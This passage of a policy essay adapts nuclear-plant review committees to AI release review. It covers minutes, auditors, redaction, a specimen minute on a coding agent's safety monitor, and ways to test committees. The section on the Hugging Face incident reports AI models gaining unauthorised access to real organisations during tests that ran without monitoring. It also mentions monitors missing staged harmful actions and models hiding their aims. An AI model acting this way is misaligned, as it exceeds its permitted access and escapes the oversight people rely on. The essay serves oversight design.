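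The federal government does not require models to be reviewed before release. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before public release, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Even if a developer takes part, government testers don't learn from examining a model what the company's own reviewers thought of it. A new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the beginning of February 2027.

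A federal investigator may still obtain a committee's minutes first. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the law firm Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents. If a company has told customers that an independent committee reviews every major release, but the committee has met only twice in a year, the FTC could use the minutes as evidence of deception, even though no law required the company to promise such reviews.

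| Possible reader | Route to the minutes | Largest penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Written demand for information needed to judge compliance | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California, under SB 53 | None; officials receive reports and summaries | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
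| New York, under the RAISE Act | None yet | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| FTC | Compulsory demand during an investigation | Depends on the violation | Investigation under way by October |
| Federal reviewers before release | None; the system is voluntary | None | Ordered in June |

### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

Because so little access is compulsory, outsiders would mostly depend on voluntary arrangements to read an American developer's minutes. The broadest is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on September 29, 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

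*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. First, companies should have internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and after deployment. These controls cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors should receive reports from the people responsible for the other three layers and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

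A nuclear manager would recognise much of this. The second layer resembles quality assurance, and in the fourth, directors fill the role of those who would receive the offsite board's findings. But the accord has no obvious counterpart to the onsite committee. A company could satisfy all four layers by regularly checking its monitoring systems, without ever asking a group of specialists whether a particular model should be released.

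The reports also go only to the directors, and none of the four layers requires the auditor to inform the government or the public. Baker Botts notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and committed to them whether or not that happens.

By early December the signatories had agreed on deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they met the administration's AI task force on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company was to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards were due by January 31, 2027. The companies would also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

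The accord produced a timetable within about nine weeks of the signing, quicker than most regulation. Outsiders could check very little of what the timetable calls for. A company can show that it has hired an auditor without disclosing which files the auditor may open. The White House described the auditor's job as monitoring "model safety", while under the accord the auditor is to assess whether the company's controls work. An auditor monitoring model safety could spend all its time testing models and never ask to see the minutes.

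The engagement letter, the contract that defines an auditor's work, should list the release review committee among the controls to be assessed and let the auditor choose which minutes to read. If a developer with 40 reviews on file hands over only its four best, the auditor can't tell how well the committee usually works. The auditor should also compare the minutes with a separate list of everything the developer released, because a release that never reached the committee has no minutes.

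Anthropic and OpenAI have both pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and OpenAI named its first four organisations in November. Embedded evaluators are in some ways closer to resident inspectors than annual auditors are, because they are present while people are still arguing about a model and may notice things nobody would have put in a report.

An NRC resident inspector has access equivalent to an employee's and can follow up any question about the licensed plant, while OpenAI's outside evaluators have defined tasks and restrictions on whom they may talk to. The NRC also sends its inspectors whether or not the company liked their last report, whereas an evaluator on a four-month contract may hesitate to criticize the company if they want another contract.

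A developer could make embedded evaluators much more useful by showing them the minutes of every meeting that considered their work. If Apollo Research warned that a model could hide its aims, and the minutes recorded "no significant concerns from external evaluators", Apollo would know that somebody had softened its warning. Few other readers could catch that mistake. This access would add little risk for the developer, because the evaluators already know the most sensitive part of the discussion.

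### If the minutes end up in court

A lawyer might advise the committee to write as little as possible, because in American lawsuits each side can demand relevant documents from the other. California is already suing OpenAI over incidents involving its models. A sentence such as "the security member thinks this monitor is inadequate" could cost a company a lot of money if the monitor later fails. Members who know this may keep their doubts to themselves or express them too vaguely to be useful.

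Committee members may write less candidly when outsiders can read their minutes. Nuclear experience doesn't show how large this danger is, because nobody knows what members of nuclear review committees would have written if inspectors couldn't read it. However, thin minutes give less protection than they seem to, because lawyers can also demand members' emails and chat messages and question them under oath about what they said. Without a proper record, a company would have to rely on those messages, including any written in frustration, and would find it harder to prove that the committee had considered the risk and had a good reason for accepting it.

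The secretary should record each member's position and the main reason for it, without quoting the discussion, and each member should be able to correct only their own entry. Any legal advice to the committee should be in a separate document. American law generally protects confidential communication with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, but inviting a lawyer to the meeting doesn't extend that protection to a safety discussion. The developer should also set the retention period before any dispute begins, since deleting records once a lawsuit is likely can lead a court to assume they contained damaging evidence.

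A committee could also keep individual names out of the shareable version. The full version needs them because, without names, nobody could tell whether an alternate had replaced the biologist or whether the same member had been outvoted six times in a row.

### What has to stay secret

Minutes can also contain details that would cause harm if they leaked. A discussion of biological risk may identify the step in making a pathogen that the model explained unusually well. A note on a filter may include the phrase that gets past it. Minutes may also reveal training methods to competitors, or the location of the weights to someone who wants to steal them.

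Dangerous information in the minutes is a good reason to restrict them, but not to exclude all outside readers. Nuclear plants also hold dangerous information, and their inspectors have to follow the site's security controls. A committee can put its most dangerous information in a numbered annex that authorised people read on a secured computer. The minutes then need only identify the annex and the conclusion the committee drew from it.

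The secretary should write the shareable version of the minutes at the same time as the full one. If the company waits until somebody asks for it, the person removing passages will know what has gone wrong since the meeting and will be tempted to label embarrassing passages as security risks. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security or the public from the documents it makes them publish. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the complete text for five years. A committee could voluntarily apply the same rule to its minutes.

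A file fingerprint is an easy way to show that nobody has rewritten the full version. It is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the file, and it changes if anyone alters even one letter. If the shareable version includes the fingerprint, an auditor who opens the full version three years later can recalculate it and compare the two. A match shows only that the minutes haven't changed since the secretary wrote them, not that they were honest to begin with.

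### Readers who can't stop anything

A sceptic could accept all this and still doubt that outside inspection matters without a regulator. The NRC's inspectors are useful because the agency can order a plant to shut down, whereas directors can ignore criticism from an auditor hired under the accord.

That is mostly right, and better minutes won't change it. But a reader doesn't need the power to stop a release to make some difference. The offsite board's chair couldn't overrule the plant manager, but could order the onsite committee to carry out a special investigation, and the manager knew that. A developer can give each outside reader one action that it can't block:

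| Reader | Action the reader can take alone |
|---|---|
| External auditor | Publish the number of releases that lacked a completed review |
| Embedded evaluator | Attach a correction to any minute that misreports its findings |
| Outside member of the committee | Put an open item on the next agenda of the board safety committee |
| Employee who worked on the model | Ask the auditor to check the shareable minutes against the full ones |

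None of these measures would stop a chief executive determined to launch, but they would make it harder for a company to run a review process that exists only on paper, which is probably the more common failure. The auditor's figure would be especially awkward to explain, because customers, insurers and the FTC can all understand a finding such as "three of eleven releases had no review."

If the law later gives an official the power to order a model withdrawn, as Article 93 of the AI Act already does for the Commission, that official will need records from the years before the law. A developer that starts keeping records only when the law requires them will have none for its earlier models, some of which will still be in use.

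### A specimen minute

The sample record below covers the coding agent from the earlier example, where the committee voted four to one to advise against release. All the details are invented. The full version goes to the committee, the chief executive, the board safety committee and the external auditor. The shareable version goes to employees who worked on the agent and to the embedded evaluators, and the company publishes it after the agent is released or cancelled.

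| Entry | Full version | Shareable version |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | Review 31, Monday, 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. | The same |
| Proposal | Release the coding agent to all paying customers on Wednesday | The same |
| Voters | Five, by name: the chair, alignment, security, operations, and the outside safety engineer. Operations has line responsibility. No alternates | Five voters, listed by seat; one with line responsibility and one from outside; no alternates |
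| Conflicts | The head of misuse safeguards, whose team built the monitor, presented it and left before the vote | The same, without the name |
| Documents | Safety case, version 4; capability results, version 2; monitor trial, version 3; known gaps; one dissenting note; an evaluator's interim findings. Members received all but the note five working days earlier | The same list and dates |
| Main evidence | The monitor missed 36 of 400 staged harmful actions, or 9%. The safety case allows 4%. Of the misses, 29 used one method, described in Annex A | The monitor missed more than twice the share that the safety case allows. Removed: the method, because it would help someone evade the monitor |
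| Known gap | Nobody tested sessions longer than two hours. Some customers run the agent overnight | The same |
| Advice | Do not release. Retrain the monitor and repeat the trial, which should take three weeks | The same |
| Vote | Four for the advice, one against, by name | Four for, one against |
| Dissent | Operations: staff can suspend an account within ten minutes, and most customers run the agent on test systems | The same reasons, attributed to one member |
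| Open items | 31.1: Retrain the monitor. Owner: misuse safeguards. Due in two weeks. 31.2: Repeat the trial with new actions, including overnight sessions. Owner: testers who did not build the monitor. Due in three weeks | The same tasks and dates, with departments as owners |
| Fingerprint | Calculated when the chair signs | Copied from the full version |

The shareable version keeps nearly everything an outsider would need to judge the process. It shows that the committee had a quorum, read the evidence in time and disagreed with the company's plan. It omits the method that evades the monitor and includes a note about the omission. Once the retrained monitor reliably catches that method, the company should restore the exact figures.

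The secretary should finish both versions by the end of the next working day, when the committee's written advice is due. After that nobody edits them. Later events go in as dated additions:

| Added | Entry |
|---|---|
| Monday, 5 p.m. | The chief executive intends to reject the advice. Signed statement attached |
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | The chair notified every member of the board safety committee |
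| Thursday, 4 p.m. | The directors allowed the release on condition that the agent asks the user before it changes any file. Reasons attached |
| Three weeks later | Item 31.2 closed. The monitor missed 11 of 400 new actions, or 2.75% |

The third addition belongs in both versions. If the shareable version ended with the committee's advice, readers would think the company had ignored the advice, and if it recorded only the directors' decision, they wouldn't know that the committee had objected. Because of the condition, a tester also has to confirm before the launch that the agent asks before it changes a file, so the secretary should add that check as item 31.3, with an owner and a deadline.

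## Judging whether a committee works

Minutes can prove that a committee met, read its papers and voted, but not that it made anything safer. At the rate in the earlier example, a developer would spend about 1,400 hours a year on reviews. Before committing that time, it might reasonably ask whether the nuclear committees have prevented any accidents.

### What the nuclear record can show

The best evidence would come from comparing similar plants with and without committees, or with strong and weak ones. This would be hard in the United States because most plants have had both committees, which leaves few plants to compare them with, and serious accidents are too rare to use as a measure. Researchers would have to count smaller events instead, such as those companies must report to the NRC. But a good committee may find and report more of these, which would make its plant look less safe.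 Researchers can get accident inquiries, inspections and expert reviews more easily, but can use them to answer only narrower questions.

The best-known inquiry concerns Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002, during a shutdown, staff found that boric acid from leaking cooling water had corroded a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, the hole went through more than six inches of steel to a thin inner lining, which held the reactor's pressure although it was not designed to. GAO (2004), the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, called the corrosion the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

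The task force concluded that the event was preventable. It blamed the NRC, the plant and the industry for not following up on earlier leaks. It also blamed the plant for not giving safety issues enough attention, and the NRC for not putting together what it knew about the plant. Companies had sometimes put off repairs because they assumed the corrosion would be trivial, and at least two such episodes had happened at Davis-Besse. An offsite board is supposed to notice patterns like this. But we can't tell from these three conclusions, which don't single out the review committees, whether the reviewers missed the warnings, weren't worried by them, or raised them without effect, and each of those failures would need a different remedy.

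Inspections show more about how a company's reviewers behave. Before the plant restarted, an NRC team spent much of 2003 checking how the owner, FirstEnergy, was correcting its management failures (NRC, 2004). The inspectors sat in on a Company Nuclear Review Board meeting, shift handovers and morning meetings to see whether managers were applying what they had learned. The inspection produced no formal findings, but the NRC couldn't close the item on its restart checklist. In a November survey, employees in several key departments had answered some questions more negatively than in March. A developer whose auditor reports "no findings" should therefore ask what the auditor was still unsure about.

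Reviews by outside experts are broader but less specific about committees. In 2010, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets international nuclear safety standards, had twenty experts examine the American system. Their report, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Report to the United States of America* (2011), praised the NRC and noted that plants' performance had improved. It also found signs that American companies were less willing than operators in many other countries to upgrade equipment voluntarily, and urged them not to rely solely on the NRC. This is a good reason for companies to have strong safety judgement of their own, but it doesn't show that a committee provides it.

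The case for nuclear committees therefore depends more on how they should work than on proof that they do work. That case is still reasonable, but an AI developer shouldn't call its own committee a proven safeguard just because nuclear plants have similar ones.

### The industry's doubts about the offsite board

The nuclear industry has questioned whether the offsite board should remain compulsory. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *EB 16-23*, an "efficiency bulletin", set out a three-phase plan. Companies would first remove the formal licensing requirement for the board. In the two later phases, they would scale the board down to what they needed to meet a standard for independent corporate oversight set by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that evaluates plants.

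The aim was an outside review process that would efficiently give an accurate picture of a plant's performance. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the change would let companies plan and target the board's work more effectively. This argument has some merit, because a board that has to cover a fixed list of subjects may spend a day on a department that has run well for years and only an hour on one with serious problems. Scaling the board down also would not abolish it, since companies would still have to meet INPO's standard.

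The case for keeping the rule is that companies are most likely to cut a board when they most need it. A company short of money will find its reviewers expensive, and a company that has missed a slow problem will see no reason to keep paying people to look for one. Managers at Davis-Besse believed it was safe to keep running until the spring of 2002, while the acid was eating into the lid. If someone had asked them that winter, they might sincerely have said the plant needed very little outside review. If the requirement is part of the licence, the company has to persuade the NRC before dropping it.

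An AI developer has more reason to keep a fixed minimum than a nuclear company does. A plant that shrinks its offsite board still has NRC inspectors and INPO's standard, while a developer that shrinks its release review committee may have only its directors and whatever auditors it has hired. The developer can get most of the flexibility the nuclear industry wanted by fixing the number of meetings and outside members in advance and letting the chair choose the subjects.

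### Whether nuclear experience applies to AI

Some critics doubt that AI developers can learn much from nuclear experience. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the main objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is hard to detect and monitor. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear work. AI also changes quickly and unpredictably, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement about how dangerous it is.

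Much of this literature concerns weapons, treaties and international agencies, and some of its objections are weaker against a committee inside a company. Companies also run nuclear power plants, and a committee member with an account on the unreleased model doesn't have to detect secret software from another country. But speed is still a problem for a committee, and so is disagreement about risk, which is harder to settle without an original design to check against.

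Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the two things are very different. Researchers can take concepts such as deterrence from nuclear history, learn from policies that failed, and see that governments once seriously discussed radical ideas such as international control of all dangerous nuclear activities. Even finding that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is useful. Many scholars have considered an AI version of the IAEA, for example, and learned a good deal from why a direct copy would fail.

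This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't justify copying a nuclear committee. Hatz accepts that transferring a policy directly requires much closer similarity than other uses of that history do, and a release review committee is a direct transfer. A designer therefore has to check each rule separately. The 24-hour notice of a disagreement needs only a committee and someone to notify, so it should work almost anywhere. The eight questions about whether a change needs approval depend on a detailed safety analysis, so they need much more adaptation.

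The works closest to this subject, on safety regulation within a country, are relatively new and fairly optimistic. They recommend, for instance, requiring developers to show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance. Several also propose a single outside body with a clear mandate to audit developers or respond to incidents. A committee that the developer appoints can help show that risks stay below the limits, but it can't replace the outside body.

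Stafford and colleagues modelled a race to develop a technology and found that spending on safety can increase overall risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. A good committee could have the same effect. A chief executive who trusts it might release a model in June that she would otherwise have held back until September. Each release could then be safer than it would have been without the review, while the company took more risk overall. So an assessor should look at how fast the company releases models as well as how carefully it reviews them.

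### The Hugging Face incident as a test of scope

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of whether a committee would review the right activities. The attack arose during internal testing, so a committee that reviewed only public releases would have missed it.

A wider set of triggers wouldn't necessarily have helped either. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the unreleased model involved, and its chief scientist explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A trigger based on dangerous capability would have depended on the same estimate, so staff who thought the model couldn't do much harm would have seen no reason to send the test for review. A review every six months would have caught the test only if it fell due at the right time. A trigger based on training compute might have brought the new model to the committee,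 but the members would still have needed some reason to ask how staff planned to test it.

The trigger most likely to have worked is the one for tests that run a model with its safeguards off or give it unusual access, as long as "safeguards" includes monitoring. The developer could make this explicit by requiring review of any test in which a model can use tools while its usual monitoring is off. Staff can tell whether a test meets that condition without predicting what the model will do.

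The committee might have approved the test anyway, since its members could have underestimated the model too. But the rule could have helped before the committee met, because a team that can avoid waiting for a review by switching on the monitor will often do so.

However, this trigger can miss tests that staff have misconfigured without realising it. Constantin also reports that three of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. If staff believe a test is properly isolated and monitored, they will truthfully answer that it needs no review. The developer therefore needs software that checks the actual settings before a test starts, and the committee should ask for proof that this software works. The committee can't review every test, but it can approve a standard test environment and require review of any test that departs from it.

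### Signs of a failing committee

A developer can count several problems that are common in failing committees. None of these counts is reliable alone, because even a good committee can score poorly, and a failing one can learn to game the measures.

| Sign | How a good committee could show it | How a bad committee could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| It never sends a proposal back | Teams fix or withdraw weak proposals before the meeting | It sends a few back over missing signatures |
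| Papers arrive late | Staff added important new test results and restarted the clock | Staff send thin, unfinished papers on time |
| Alternates attend often | One regular member has a long illness | Regular members attend but haven't read the papers |
| Conditions stay open past their deadlines | The committee sets difficult conditions and insists on evidence | Staff mark conditions as met without evidence |
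| Incidents occur in areas it never reviewed | The company looks hard for small incidents and records them all | Staff don't record incidents, or call them product faults |

The developer should read some of the cases behind each number, which takes an afternoon or two. If staff closed 30 conditions in a year, an auditor can pick five and ask to see the test results. If alternates filled a quarter of the places, the auditor can check whether they asked as many questions as regular members.

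Incidents in unreviewed areas deserve the most attention because they can reveal a fault in the rules even when committee members are doing their jobs well. After each one, someone should ask which trigger should have sent the matter to the committee. If no trigger covered it, the developer needs a new one; otherwise, someone ignored or misread the rule. Counting incidents is of little use unless the developer has already defined what an incident is. Ortega, in one of the works that Hatz reviews, recommends that developers decide in advance which events they will report.

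Combining all these signs into one score for the directors could hide a serious problem. FirstEnergy did something similar when deciding whether Davis-Besse's safety culture was good enough to restart the plant. Managers rated dozens of attributes red, yellow, white or green, then combined the ratings. When inspectors asked how, the company produced a system based on simple averages. The NRC team objected that averaging serious problems with minor ones could have led to a wrong recommendation to restart.

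Averaging ratings can hide a serious problem. Suppose green is worth 3 points, white 2, yellow 1 and red 0. Sixteen greens and one red average 2.8, which rounds to green, even if the red rating is for staff being afraid to report danger. FirstEnergy replaced the averages with a process that relied on judgement, and the inspectors had no concerns about the new process. A developer should likewise give its directors the separate figures and a short explanation of the worst one.

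### Twenty approvals in a row

A release review committee's approvals alone can't show whether it works. If it has approved 20 packages in a row, it may be a rubber stamp, or teams may have learned what it expects and now fix their problems before submitting.

A run of approvals is only weak evidence that a committee is a rubber stamp. Suppose a working committee notices the flaw in 80% of packages that have a serious one, and a rubber stamp notices it in 5%. If teams prepare well and only one package in 40 has a serious flaw, the working committee has a 67% chance of approving 20 in a row, and the rubber stamp has a 98% chance. A director who began by thinking the two equally likely should, after 20 straight approvals, raise the chance of a rubber stamp from 50% to 59%.

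If one package in ten is flawed, the same record is much more suspicious, and the director's figure rises to 83%. So the director first needs to know how many flawed packages reach the committee. If the committee is a rubber stamp, there may be nobody inside the company who knows that number.

One way to test a committee is to send it packages with known flaws. An external auditor could write three a year. In one, the safety case might cite a monitoring trial that used an older version of the monitor. In another, the team might have tested a filter only in English, although the product is about to launch in 40 languages. Each flaw should be serious and missing from the summary, but visible to someone who reads the full package carefully.

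The table shows what each result would mean, starting from the director's 59%. It assumes that the committee's chance of noticing a flaw is the same each time.

| Flawed packages noticed | Chance if the committee works | Chance if it is a rubber stamp | Director's new estimate that it is a rubber stamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of three | 0.8% | 85.7% | 99% |
| One | 9.6% | 13.5% | 67% |
| Two | 38.4% | 0.7% | 3% |
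| Three | 51.2% | 0.01% | Less than 0.1% |

The director learns far more from three packages than from the 20 approvals, unless the committee notices exactly one flaw. In that case the auditor should submit a few more packages.

The proposed change in each test package should be fictitious or already withdrawn, so that nobody can release anything based on the committee's advice. One manager will have to present it convincingly, so at least that manager, the auditor and one director must know it is a test. The auditor should tell the members as soon as they have voted. Members should know from the start that such tests happen, just as employees at many companies know that some suspicious emails come from their own security department. Surprising the members would make one result slightly more reliable but would damage trust.

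A committee could also notice every planted flaw by objecting to everything. The auditor should therefore include at least one sound package and see whether the committee lets it through.

Each full review takes about 100 hours of members' time, so testing a committee with three flawed packages and a sound one would take 400 hours a year. That would add a third to the 1,200 hours members would spend on 12 real reviews. Testing the people who handle smaller changes takes much less time, because a single review takes four hours and screening takes minutes. Screening may be the best place to start, since three-quarters of the changes in the earlier example went no further than screening.

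A committee could pass every test and still overlook a new kind of danger, because the auditor who prepares the test packages can only plant flaws that someone has already thought of. The results also don't show whether the chief executive listens to the committee. And a chief executive who wants to be rid of a strict reviewer could use the results to do it, by pointing to a flaw that the reviewer missed. The auditor should therefore report results to the directors for the committee as a whole, without scores for individual members.

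### The outside assessment every two years

Constellation Energy Nuclear Group had an independent organisation evaluate the effectiveness of its independent monitoring and assessment every two years. The company gave the Nuclear Industry Evaluation Program as an example of a suitable evaluator. Senior managers received the results, and the company had to correct problems as needed.

The clause didn't expressly name the onsite committee or the offsite board. But the same chapter of the company's rules counted the work of both as part of the assessment function, so it is reasonable to read the clause as covering them. The clause didn't require the evaluator to report to anyone outside the company.

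Two years between assessments is too long for an AI developer. A company that releases a major model every two months would release 12 in that time, and a committee that stopped working after the first release could advise on the other 11 before anyone outside noticed. Yearly assessments would be better, with an extra one after any serious incident. Constellation Energy Nuclear Group also allowed extra assessments wherever it doubted that its quality program was working.

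Two of the company's other rules would suit an AI assessor. Assessors had to use acceptance criteria chosen beforehand, which makes it harder to explain away a bad result. For example, a developer could decide in January that closing fewer than 90% of conditions on time would count as a failure. Assessments also had to focus first on the quality of the end product and second on procedures.

An assessor following that second rule would start with models already in use and read the minutes afterwards. For each of three released models, the assessor would check whether the main claims the committee accepted had held up. If the safety case allowed a monitor to miss 4% of harmful actions, the assessor would sample the agent's real activity and estimate what percentage the monitor missed.

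The assessor should also talk to people the company didn't choose. At Davis-Besse, the NRC team interviewed 39 randomly selected employees below management level from every department, and another 20 people at supervisor level or above. An assessor at an AI company could ask a similar sample what they would do if they thought a release was unsafe, and whether they know of anything that should have gone to the committee but didn't.
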